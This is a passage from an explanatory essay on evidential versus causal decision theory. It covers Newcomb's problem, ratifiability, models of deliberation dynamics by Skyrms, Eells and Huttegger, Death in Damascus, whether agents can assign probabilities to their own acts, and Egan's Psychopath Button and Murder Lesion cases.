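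Another of Demski's examples is an absent-minded football fan who can never remember which team he supports, but knows that when he buys merchandise on impulse, he nearly always picks the right team's. Suppose he sees four teams' mugs, the right one is worth +10 to him and any other −10, and his impulse purchases are right 90% of the time. Under EDT, buying whichever mug he picks is worth +8. Under CDT, each mug has a one-in-four chance of being the right one, so each is worth −5 and he should buy nothing. (Demski supposes that the fan's true loyalty slightly raises the value he calculates for the right mug, just enough to break ties, so his choices can be reliable even though he is following a theory.) Buying a mug seems clearly right here, since his choice is good evidence about what he likes. A hidden preference can therefore count against either theory, depending on whether the evidence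 an act provides is useful to the agent or merely unwelcome.

### Learning from repeated choices

An agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice may learn its preferences. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), part of his series *CDT=EDT?*, Demski proposes that a learning agent should not have expectations about its acts that experience could systematically correct.

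His example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying. The agent always gets 0, though the other move would have earned 1. A CDT agent doesn't know which move it will make, so it doesn't know which one the opponent will beat. It comes to expect 1/2 from each move, however often it gets 0. An EDT agent expects 0 from each. If the agent could also decline to play and receive 1/4, an EDT agent would decline, while a CDT agent would keep playing because it expects 1/2.

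This principle counts against the CDT robots in the hunted-robots case, even though they do better than the EDT robots. A CDT smoke-lover expects −40 from smoking, but robots that smoke average close to −90, because all the smoke-lovers smoke and almost nobody else does. The EDT robots correctly forecast that 60% of smokers will be destroyed.

Whether the CDT robots stop smoking depends on how they correct their mistake. If they learn only that smokers nearly always die and abstainers nearly always survive, and compare their acts on that basis, they reason as EDT does and will stop smoking. But if a robot takes its past smoking as a sign that it is a smoke-lover, it will conclude that it is doomed whether or not it smokes, and will keep smoking.

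An EDT robot could also learn its type from its past choices, if it remembered them and lived long enough. But it would learn slowly, because EDT gives it a reason to avoid revealing its type. With an exploration rate of 1%, a smoke-lover at first smokes only about 1.5% of the time, and it could take hundreds of choices for that rate to become noticeable. As it grew more confident that it was a smoke-lover, it would smoke more often, and once it was certain, it would always smoke, as CDT recommends. It could learn its type sooner from other kinds of choices on which the two types differ.

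Demski adds the major caveat that experience corrects only expectations about acts the agent keeps performing. If no robot ever smoked, even by accident, the robots could believe anything about what happens to smokers.

By 2019 Demski had given up the main claim of the series, that EDT and CDT are the same theory in the cases that matter most. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* he notes that his arguments relied on every act having some chance of being performed. They also assumed that the agent was certain of whatever it observed. This second assumption matters for self-knowledge because introspection can be wrong. An EDT robot that had glimpsed the hunter's list and was 95% sure of seeing its own number there would still abstain almost half the time.

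## What an agent learns about itself while deliberating

Demski's robots found out what they wanted only by acting. An agent who can watch herself deliberate may learn about herself before she acts, because she notices which act she is leaning towards. In Newcomb's problem, her leaning is evidence about what the opaque box contains, and that evidence can change which act she leans towards.

Eells had not said which stage of this process the metatickle describes. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT, gave an answer in 1981. Huttegger quotes him as holding that the beliefs and desires behind a choice are those the agent has when deliberation ends. Her act may well be evidence about the box when she starts deliberating, but Jeffrey thought that by the end her beliefs already reflect that evidence and the act adds nothing to it.

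### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey based a test for acts on this idea. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident that she will perform it. His slogan, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made the test precise. Let U(C | A) be the value CDT would give to act C if the agent had just learned that she was going to perform A:

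U(C | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(C & K)

The sum runs over the states K, and P already reflects everything the agent knows. A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(C | A) for every alternative C. Since U(A | A) equals EDT's value for A, the test compares this value with the values the agent would assign to her other options once she had settled on A.

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, an agent who has settled on taking only the opaque box thinks there is a 90% chance that it is full. Taking only that box is then worth $900,000 to her and taking both is worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has settled on taking both boxes, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the opaque box is full. Taking both is then worth $101,000 and taking only the opaque box is worth $100,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

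Jeffrey's own version was slightly different, and he lost faith in it within two years. He supposed that the agent had made a final decision, then compared what she might actually do, including acts that went against the decision. In van Fraassen's example of the slipping prisoners, even a prisoner who has decided to confess would rank silence higher, because if she slipped and stayed silent, her partner had probably slipped too. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure it was the right choice.

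Sobel preferred to object with his popcorn case. Suppose the cinema-goer has decided to stay in her seat and then finds herself walking to the lobby. She would naturally conclude that the subliminal message had worked and that there was popcorn after all. With the numbers used earlier, going would then be worth 9 and staying −0.05. So staying fails the test and going passes it, even though she has good reason to think the popcorn has run out.

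The definition in Skyrms avoids both results. Confessing passes its test, because it is better for the prisoner whatever her partner does. In the popcorn case both acts pass, so the cinema-goer needs another way to choose between them. But the definition depends on first separating the agent's acts from the states they can't influence, and this takes causal judgement, which Jeffrey had hoped to leave out of decision theory. Skyrms concluded that anyone who has made this separation might as well follow CDT.

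### Skyrms's law of motion

Jeffrey's other idea, that an act stops being evidence by the end of deliberation, doesn't need the test, but it does need an account of how deliberation brings this about. Skyrms supplied one in 1982. *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) traces Skyrms's whole project to this dispute with Eells and Jeffrey.

Let q be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. Skyrms's law of motion makes q follow her current evaluation of the acts:

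- q rises while V(both boxes) > V(one box)
- q falls while V(both boxes) < V(one box)
- q stays put when the two are equal

V is the value EDT gives to an act, so the agent becomes more confident that she will do whatever EDT currently favours. This is reasonable if her present evaluation is her best guess at her final one.

The law alone doesn't help Eells, because if the probability that the box is full stays at 90% given one-boxing and 10% given two-boxing, EDT favours one box throughout and q falls to zero. Skyrms therefore added a second assumption to represent the metatickle, that the gap between those two conditional probabilities changes continuously with q and shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. On this assumption, an agent who is nearly certain what she will do already has nearly all the evidence that her act could give her.

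In *Decision*, a later chapter, Jeffrey imagines that the agent and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn. Some tickets are marked "1" and the rest "2", in an unknown proportion. The agent's ticket determines her choice, and the predictor's determines the prediction. At first the agent treats every proportion as equally likely. As she deliberates, her opinion shifts towards all the tickets being marked "1" or all being marked "2". The more certain she is about the proportion, the less she can learn from her own ticket about the predictor's.

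| Probability that she takes both boxes | Gap between the conditional probabilities | EDT favours |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.01 points | both boxes, by $900 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | neither |
| 99% | 0.99 points | one box, by $8,901 |
| 50% | 33.3 points | one box, by $332,333 |
| 1% | 0.99 points | one box, by $8,901 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | neither |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | both boxes, by $900 |

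One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected value when one-boxing makes the million dollars 0.1 percentage points more likely, because that difference is worth $1,000, the amount in the transparent box.

Under the law of motion, an agent who starts undecided, at 50%, favours one box, so q falls until it reaches about 0.1%, where the acts tie. If q fell further, the gap would become too small to outweigh the $1,000, and she would lean back towards both boxes. If q rose, the gap would widen and she would lean back towards one. The tie at 0.1% is therefore a stable equilibrium, which she returns to after any small disturbance. The tie at 99.9% is unstable. An agent who starts just below it moves down to 0.1%, and only one who starts above it becomes certain that she will take both boxes, which is also a stable equilibrium.

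If she starts anywhere below that point, she stays stuck, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She is almost sure she will take one box, and her act is still slightly correlated with the contents. Deliberation has not made the theories agree, because CDT forbids one-boxing while EDT, which gives the two acts equal value, arguably permits either.

The resting points don't depend on the exact speed at which q changes. Harper reports Skyrms's proof that they are the same for any rule that "seeks the good", roughly one that shifts probability towards acts better than the agent's current mixture of leanings. Harper also suggests that if an undecided agent had to choose at once, her act probabilities would be the best estimate of what she would do. Someone stuck at a 0.1% probability of taking both boxes would almost certainly take only one.

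Jeffrey drew a more hopeful conclusion from the urn. He assumed that the agent's opinion drifts towards the twos and calculated that she would come to prefer both boxes after about a minute's thought. His arithmetic is right, but nothing in EDT makes her opinion drift that way. If her evaluations drive the drift, her opinion moves towards the ones and stops exactly where her preference would have changed.

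### Eells's reply

Eells answered in *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984), keeping Skyrms's second assumption but dropping the law of motion. His agent also cares about how quickly she reaches a decision, so she avoids lingering in indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that this would lead her to two-box.

Huttegger objects that this amounts to a new decision theory, whereas Eells wanted to show that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT. Whether an agent rushes or dawdles helps determine her choice here, but EDT doesn't represent that trait in her preferences about outcomes. Huttegger also doubts that urgency favours two boxes. The urn example supports his doubt, since an agent who is 99.9% sure she will one-box and wants to finish deliberating quickly could do so most easily by taking one box.

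A defender of Eells could answer the complaint about preferences by assigning negative utility to delay. This wouldn't resolve the doubt about direction, because wanting to avoid delay gives the agent a reason to stop deliberating but no reason to settle on a particular answer.

### Letting the correlation fade by itself

Huttegger keeps the law of motion but changes Skyrms's other assumption, that the correlation fades as the agent becomes more certain of her act. Eells's idea was that the correlation fades because she learns about her beliefs and desires, which she could do while still undecided. In Skyrms's model she stops deliberating as soon as the acts tie, even though her act is still evidence about the box and she has more to learn.

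So he treats the two conditional probabilities as variables in their own right. Write x for the probability that the box is full given one-boxing and y for the probability that it is full given two-boxing. Three things then happen during deliberation:

- if x is greater than y, x falls and y rises
- if y is greater than x, y falls and x rises
- once x and y are equal, they stay equal

Meanwhile q follows Skyrms's law. Suppose the agent starts with q at 50%, x at 90% and y at 10%, and the 80-point gap between x and y halves in each round of thought. After five rounds the gap is 2.5 points and the expected payoff of one-boxing is still $24,000 higher, so she has been growing more confident that she will take one box. After ten rounds the gap is below 0.08 points and the expected payoff of two-boxing is about $219 higher, so q rises from then on. As the gap vanishes, the advantage of two-boxing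 approaches $1,000, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

Deliberation that starts anywhere else in the interior ends at the same point. If the gap is already small, or if two-boxing is the better sign of a full box, she moves towards two-boxing at once. If the gap is large, she moves towards one-boxing for a while and then reverses. The tie that stopped her in Skyrms's model no longer does so, because x and y keep converging after she reaches it. The state of indecision is also fragile, because even if her thinking did pause at the tie, the slightest further weakening of the correlation would set her moving again.

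The shift takes time, however. An agent who had to choose after five rounds of deliberation would take one box, so her choice can depend on how long she is allowed to think.

Her final opinion about whether the box is full depends on the model's assumptions. In the simplest version, x and y add up to one, so she finishes with even odds that the box is full. This is strange for someone who is sure she will take both boxes and trusts the predictor, and Huttegger calls it an artefact. If x and y can vary independently, she may finish with other odds, and with one extra assumption she finishes certain that the box is empty. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect her choice, since two-boxing is $1,000 better at any odds.

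Once x equals y, EDT must recommend two-boxing, so anyone who grants that deliberation makes them equal has granted most of the conclusion. Huttegger adds a path from the ordinary starting point to that equality on which the agent doesn't get stuck. The model doesn't establish whether real or ideal deliberation follows this path.

### Where the correlation might not fade

Agents who start out certain of something can be exceptions. Under many rules of deliberation, an agent who begins certain that the predictor cannot err stays certain of it, so the gap between the EDT and CDT values never closes and EDT goes on recommending one box. Huttegger notes this technical point in passing, but a theorem in Skyrms makes it more important. The theorem is that no coherent and continuous way of deliberating makes the EDT and CDT values of every act agree at the end for every set of starting beliefs.

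The proof uses a Nice Demon, who has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose. She gets 1 if she performs the first act and he predicted it, 2 if she performs the second and he predicted that, and otherwise nothing. She is certain that he is right, and 90% sure that she will perform the first act. While she deliberates, she can't coherently start to think that he might be wrong. If she did, a bettor could get from her for free a bet that pays $1 if the demon errs, and later sell it back to her at a positive price. EDT therefore values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout, while CDT initially values them at 0.9 and 0.2. If each agent deliberates by the law of motion, using her own theory's values, the EDT agent ends up choosing the second act and getting 2, and the CDT agent ends up choosing the first and getting 1.

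Skyrms allows that this may not be decisive, because a defender could say that these ideal agents should never have such beliefs. That reply would rule out perfect predictors, which many versions of Newcomb's problem include.

Huttegger also concedes that deliberation doesn't always produce information, since an agent may just go round in circles, and that it may be unable to uncover some evidence, as when she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. In such cases she believes that something other than her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts is influencing her choice. Huttegger says that she is of two minds and does not act with integrity. He thinks the theories are reconciled only for agents who expect their own reasons to settle what they do. He regards this as the natural setting for decision theory, and adds that a CDT agent with hidden influences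 is also in a bad position, even if she makes the right choice.

EDT can recommend two-boxing without full screening off, but with the usual payoffs the remaining correlation must be very weak. If hidden influences make the prize even half a percentage point more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by $4,000. EDT can recommend two-boxing despite a stronger correlation when the prize in the opaque box is smaller relative to the sure gain. In *Decision*, Jeffrey considers a prisoner's dilemma in which the larger stake is only ten times the smaller one, so the acts tie at a gap of 10 percentage points.

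By the time he wrote that chapter, Jeffrey had come to doubt that someone in this position is making a decision. He says that a smoker who thinks a gene governs her choice is trying to discover how her mind is already made up. Huttegger is less harsh and treats her as an agent, though a flawed one.

Lewis's objection that some people don't know their own minds applies here too. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare EDT and CDT at their best, and that a theory can guide an agent only if she has access to the beliefs and desires it takes as inputs. The access needn't be conscious. Demski's robots give some reason to doubt this reply, since they act on desires they have no beliefs about.

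### Death in Damascus

Two-boxing is dominant in Newcomb's problem, so once the act is no longer evidence, the agent's exact beliefs about the box don't matter. Khan tests the model on Death in Damascus, which has no dominant act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the case into the debate in 1978. In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She will die if and only if she is in the city written in his appointment book, and he reliably predicts where she will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1.

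| | Death's book lists Damascus | Death's book lists Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death is right 99% of the time, whichever city she chooses. Under CDT, fleeing has the higher expected utility if she has settled on staying (8.9 against 0.1), and staying has the higher expected utility if she has settled on fleeing (9.9 against −0.9). Neither act is therefore ratifiable, and as Schwarz points out, a rule of choosing among ratifiable acts gives no guidance in a case like this.

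Armendt (2019) says in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Skyrms's Mean Demon has the same form. This case also limits what an agent can know about herself. Skyrms proved that if an agent knows that she will deliberate and then do whatever CDT recommends, and also knows how she will break any tie, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. If no act is ratifiable, she can't know both things. She can know that she will deliberate and follow CDT without knowing how she will break ties, but only if her beliefs make the two acts exactly equal in value.

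Under EDT without deliberation, Tereza should stay, since staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9. CDT gives no stable verdict unless she deliberates, and on the philosopher James Joyce's version of causal deliberation, she settles on a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Khan takes this as the answer that an EDT agent would have to match. She puts the probability at 0.474. The payoffs in her table and a 99% accurate Death give about 0.449, but her argument works with either figure.

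She then applies Huttegger's model. Let x now be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and y the probability that he is in Aleppo given that she flees. EDT's values are:

V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

EDT is indifferent between staying and fleeing when x + y = 0.9. It favours staying when the sum is higher and fleeing when it is lower. In a cube whose three dimensions are x, y and the probability of fleeing, the points where x + y = 0.9 form a flat surface, which Khan calls the plane of indifference.

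In Newcomb's problem the corresponding condition is x − y = 0.001. EDT's advice depends on the *difference* between the conditional probabilities, and deliberation removes that difference, so every path to x = y ends on the two-boxing side. In Death in Damascus the advice depends on their *sum*, and making x and y equal doesn't by itself determine the sum.

Khan thinks the most plausible assumption is that x and y meet at their average, since both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust. She calls this the shortest path. Along it x + y never changes, so Tereza can't cross the plane. With a 99% accurate Death, x starts at 1% and y at 99%, so x + y is 1 and both end at 50%. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If Death were only 85% accurate about people who flee, x + y would be 0.86 and she would become certain that she will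 flee. In both cases she ends up doing what EDT recommended before she deliberated.

On other paths, the outcome depends on how x and y converge. If x rose to meet y at 99%, she would stay. If y fell to meet x at 1%, she would flee. To end with the causal deliberator's probability of fleeing, she would have to reach the line where x and y are both 45% just as her act probability had the right value, because it stops changing once she is on that line. That requires a path other than the shortest one, and the right balance between how fast her leaning changes and how fast the correlation fades. She could also start on the plane with the right probability, but then deliberation would have contributed nothing. Khan reasonably calls such an agreement forced.

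The proof covers any case of this form. If survival is worth a, death is worth b, and fleeing reduces the payoff by c, the plane lies where x + y = (a − b − c)/(a − b). It crosses the region where x equals y, so the starting point and the path matter. For Newcomb-like payoffs, where a and b are the two possible contents of the opaque box and c is the sure gain, the plane lies where x − y = c/(a − b). It is parallel to the region where x equals y and never meets it.

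Tereza ends her deliberation certain that she will stay and knowing that Death is a reliable predictor, yet, strangely, she thinks he is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus. The Newcomb agent who gave even odds on the million had a similar mismatch in her beliefs, but it was harmless. Tereza's choice depends on the mismatch, because if she inferred from her certainty about staying that Death is probably waiting for her there, she would want to flee.

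The natural fix is to let Tereza's beliefs about Death follow her leaning, much as Huttegger's extra assumption made a confident two-boxer believe that the box was empty. As she grew surer of staying, x and y would both fall, and fleeing would start to look better. In a simple version, she swings back and forth and settles where Death has a 45% chance of being in Aleppo, as the causal deliberator does. So agreement is possible, but it comes from an added rule about how an agent's leaning should change her view of the predictor, which neither the law of motion nor the fading of the correlation supplies.

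## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own choice

In Huttegger's model, the agent finishes deliberating certain that she will take both boxes. This certainty causes a technical problem for EDT, because the usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(K | A) = P(K & A) / P(A)

If an agent is certain that she will take both boxes, one-boxing has probability zero, and the probability of any outcome given one-boxing is zero divided by zero. EDT then leaves the value of one-boxing undefined and can't rank the two acts.

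### Acts with probability zero

The simplest remedy is to ensure that she is never quite certain. Demski's exploration rate does this for his robots, and game theorists do something similar when they suppose that a player's hand may tremble, producing a move she didn't intend. The ratio is then defined, but it reflects what happens when she slips, so what EDT recommends depends on the kind of error she has in mind. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about what people settle on, and one in a thousand of those who settle on both boxes fumbles and takes only one. The fumblers find the opaque box full 10% of the time, like everyone else who settled on both, so EDT values one-boxing at $100,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But if her remaining doubt is about whether she will change her mind, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and EDT recommends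 it.

Assigning small chances of error also fails when there are too many options for each to have a positive probability. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, points out that probability zero doesn't always mean impossibility. An agent who can stop a dial at any point, and thinks all the points equally likely, has to give each point probability zero while regarding each as possible.

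The other remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that the agent can have a probability for K given A without having one for A. Hájek prefers this reading of EDT in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Frank Ramsey had already allowed for such probabilities in the 1920s. Rabinowicz suggests in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that they are consistent only if the gaps in the agent's probabilities can be filled so that the ratio rule holds for everything with a probability above zero.

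That condition doesn't restrict probabilities given an act whose own probability is exactly zero. An agent certain of two-boxing could consistently set the probability of a full box given one-boxing at 90%, 10% or any other value. The predictor's record gives her a reason to choose 90% if she imagines herself one-boxing the way other people do. This seems a better remedy than an invented slip, though she still has to judge which way of one-boxing to imagine.

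### The case against self-prediction

Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to her own options. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi defended it in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that the agent gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would remove the zero-probability problem, but the strong thesis would extend it to every act, because the ratio that defines probabilities conditional on an act would have no denominator.

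Spohn and Levi both argue from betting. If someone would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and on their view that rate is also her probability. Now take a diner who prefers white wine to red by 4 units of utility. A bet that she will order red costs 10 and pays 15. If she buys the bet and orders red, she gains 5 from the bet and loses 4 on the wine, so she should do both. Another bet on red costs 4 and pays 6. The odds are the same, but she would gain only 2, so she should decline it and order white. Whether she should take a bet depends on the net gain and not on the odds. So she has no betting rate for ordering red, and Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it either. (The numbers are from Rabinowicz.)

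Levi considers an agent who prefers act a to act b and can buy a bet that she will choose a. She can guarantee a win by choosing a, which she prefers anyway, so she should be willing to pay up to the full prize for the bet. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1. If this rate is also her probability of choosing a, she is certain that she will choose a, and Levi thinks that b is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so a theory of rational choice would never rule out an act that was still open to the agent. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her own choices.

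Spohn also argues that act probabilities would have no use. A decision maker, he writes, "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to get out of bed. The fact that she will probably stay in bed is no reason to stay there, and it can't be a reason to get up either, because deciding to get up would undermine the prediction. White accepts this argument but notes that it applies only to the choice a person is making now. If someone expects to say something cruel to her mother on the phone, that may well affect whether she should call.

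### Replies to Spohn and Levi

Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake worrying. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. Bets on one's own acts have the same defect, and Hájek and Rabinowicz both conclude that probabilities can differ from betting rates.

Rabinowicz also finds a gap in Levi's argument. An agent may be willing to buy the bet and choose a, yet unwilling to buy the bet without knowing what she will choose. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but she shouldn't accelerate if she might fail to swerve. Levi answers that the agent controls both the bet and the act, which leaves no room for such doubts. He argues that if she considers the bet separately, she is forecasting her act rather than deliberating about it.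 He adds that his argument was always conditional. He accepts that an agent can have act probabilities without incoherence, but thinks they are useless if they can't be used to calculate expected values.

It may be possible to measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts. Rabinowicz imagines a contract that requires the agent to buy or sell a bet on her own act, as the other party chooses. She has no idea which the other party will choose, so the contract gives her no incentive to perform the act or to avoid it. Suppose she is 70% sure that she will order red, and the bet pays 10 if she does. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 6, buying has an expected value of 1 and selling −1. If she judges contracts by their worst expected value, she will accept only the price that matches her probability. Rabinowicz concedes that other rules for choosing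 under ignorance, including Levi's, give different results, and that such complete ignorance is rare. The example still shows that act probabilities can have some connection with betting.

Ordinary examples also make the strong thesis hard to believe. A woman is choosing between two job offers when one university raises its salary by $10,000. Hájek finds it natural for her to think at once that she is more likely to take that job, even though she hasn't decided. The thesis also restricts beliefs about other people. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, the thesis implies that he can't assign a probability to her worrying.

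The philosopher Huw Price argued that an agent's authority over her own acts overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that an agent who knows more about her act than onlookers do has a reason to assign it a probability.

James Joyce gave a different reply in 2002, which Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. He treats the agent's belief about what she will decide as self-fulfilling. As an act comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and because the decision is hers, her confidence is itself evidence that she will. She may therefore ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce agrees with Spohn that an act's probability is never a reason to perform it, but he thinks act probabilities are needed to explain how deliberation produces an act.

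Liu and Price consider the dispute between Joyce and Levi largely verbal. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, while writers in Ramsey's tradition count it as something else and say that the belief comes only afterwards. Predicting an act is still different from deciding on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes volunteers who let neuroscientists control their thoughts through a chip. When the scientists announce that they will send a volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, she can predict that she will go without having decided to go.

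Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. She describes the underlying idea as a ban on considering evidence about what one is likely to choose. An agent could obey this ban and still have probabilities for its own acts.

The replies succeed against the betting argument, which shows at most that act probabilities are hard to measure. Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no use matters more for decision theory, and whether it is true depends on the decision problem.

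### Newcomb's problem without act probabilities

If the strong thesis is true, it also applies to anything for which the act is evidence. Rabinowicz gives the general formula. With a 90% accurate predictor, it becomes:

P(one box) = (P(full) − 0.1) / 0.8

An agent who thinks there is a 30% chance that the opaque box is full is therefore committed to a 25% chance that she will take one box. If she can't assign a probability to her own choice, she can't assign one to the box being full either.

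If an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choice, CDT has no expected utility for either act, because calculating one requires the probability that the box is full, which depends on how likely the agent is to choose each act. CDT can still recommend two-boxing, because that act is dominant. EDT needs only the probability that the box is full conditional on each act. If these conditional probabilities are basic, rather than defined in terms of unconditional ones, EDT still recommends one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

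The thesis is a bigger problem for attempts to reconcile them. Skyrms and Huttegger model deliberation as a change in the agent's probability of two-boxing, but if the strong thesis is true, there is no such probability. Eells's original metatickle argument doesn't need one. If the agent's beliefs and desires screen off her act from the prediction, a probability for the box's contents reveals nothing about what she will do, so it is compatible with the thesis.

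Jeffrey came to doubt that someone facing Newcomb's problem is making a decision at all, and act probabilities matter to this question too. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) replies that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own immediate acts, and that they can thereby create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that they count against EDT.

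### When CDT's advice depends on act probabilities

The probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts can change how CDT values her options without changing what it recommends. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always have the same contents. Both contain $100 if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if it forecast Righty. CDT values each box at $82 if she is 80% confident that she will take Lefty, and at $28 if she is 20% confident. Either way, CDT is indifferent between the boxes, while EDT recommends Lefty because taking it is evidence that both boxes contain $100.

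The advice does change in Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Let a world without psychopaths be worth +10 to him, dying −100, and leaving things as they are 0. If q is his probability that he is a psychopath, CDT values pressing at:

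U(press) = 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

Refraining is worth 0, so CDT recommends pressing when q is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and refraining when it is higher. The value of q depends on whether he expects to press. Suppose 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of people who would refrain.

| Paul's probability that he will press | His probability that he is a psychopath | CDT value of pressing |
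|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | +8.9 |
| 4.5% | 5% | +4.5 |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

If Paul thinks he probably won't press, CDT recommends pressing. As he comes to expect that he will press, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and CDT then recommends refraining, so neither act is ratifiable. EDT uses the 90% figure however likely he thinks he is to press, so it values pressing at −89 and recommends refraining.

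Egan thinks that pressing is plainly irrational. Informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory, conducted for *Egan and Agents*, strongly supported him. Anyone who says CDT simply recommends pressing must be assuming that Paul starts out confident he won't press.

The Murder Lesion, also Egan's, has the same structure. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder and also spoils their aim, so most people who shoot miss. Let a hit be worth +10, a miss −100 and not shooting 0, and suppose that people with the lesion always miss and others always hit. Under CDT, shooting is then worth +4.5 if she thinks the chance that she has the lesion is 5%, and −89 if she thinks it is 90%. The two options are again equally good at 1/11. She can't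 find out whether she has the lesion by practising at a shooting range, because it affects her aim only when she is trying to kill.

In both cases, EDT and CDT would agree if the agent had full self-knowledge. Under both theories, Paul should press if he knows that he isn't a psychopath and refrain if he knows that he is.

### Equilibrium versions of CDT

One response is to require the agent to finish deliberating before she acts on CDT's advice. Frank Arntzenius proposed a theory of this kind in *No Regrets* (2008). The agent deliberates as Skyrms described, using CDT's values, until her act probabilities stop changing.

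If Paul starts with a 5% probability of pressing, pressing is worth about +4, so he becomes more likely to press. If he starts at 20%, pressing is worth about −10.7, so he becomes less likely to press. Either way he settles at 1/11, where pressing and not pressing are worth the same. With these figures, 1/11 happens to be both his probability of pressing and his probability of being a psychopath. Paul's starting point doesn't affect where he ends up, which fits Joyce's view that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what she will do. But he must still take into account what pressing would reveal about him.

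Arntzenius treats these final probabilities as a "mixed decision". Joyce, who developed his own equilibrium version of CDT in 2012, holds that the agent may pick either act once they tie. Both versions weaken Egan's objection because neither requires Paul to press. But Egan thinks pressing should be forbidden, and neither version forbids it.

A defender of CDT can answer that the remaining intuition against pressing relies on the 90% figure, as EDT does, and that two-boxers have already rejected that way of evaluating acts. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, similarly argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Egan and Agents* offers a reason to treat the two kinds of case differently. Pressing would give Paul evidence about what pressing will cause, and it seems unwise for him to ignore that.

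Armendt thinks CDT needs no equilibrium requirement. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, he defends an "unadorned" CDT, argues that the Murder Lesion is not a counterexample, and denies that instability is a problem. The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because he also uses Skyrms's model of deliberation, and Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* lists him with Arntzenius and Joyce as an advocate of the dynamic approach.

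His position fits his earlier answer to Eells, that CDT already lets an agent use what she learns by watching herself deliberate. On that view, CDT can recommend that Paul press the button when he is 5% confident that he is a psychopath and refrain when he is 90% confident, and be right both times. The view is consistent, but it gives Paul little help in deciding when to stop deliberating.

### Why Newcomb's problem is different

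In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is dominant, so a change in the agent's prediction of her own choice changes CDT's values for both acts by the same amount. If she goes from 5% to 90% sure that she will take one box, the value of each act rises by $680,000 and CDT still recommends two-boxing.

Neither of Paul's acts is dominant, so he has a reason to find out whether he is a psychopath. If the probability that he is one is 5%, pressing has an expected utility of 4.5. If he could first take a perfectly reliable test, he would press only after a negative result, and his expected utility would rise to 9.5, so the test is worth 5 to him. A two-boxer would gain nothing by looking into the opaque box before choosing, because she would take both boxes whatever she saw.

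The strong thesis, which Spohn raised as a difficulty for EDT, is therefore a bigger problem for CDT in Egan's cases than in Newcomb's problem. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can't have a probability that he is a psychopath without a probability that he will press, and neither act is dominant, so CDT can't recommend either. EDT would still recommend that he refrain, provided that its conditional probabilities are basic.

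## When the agent knows which decision theory it follows

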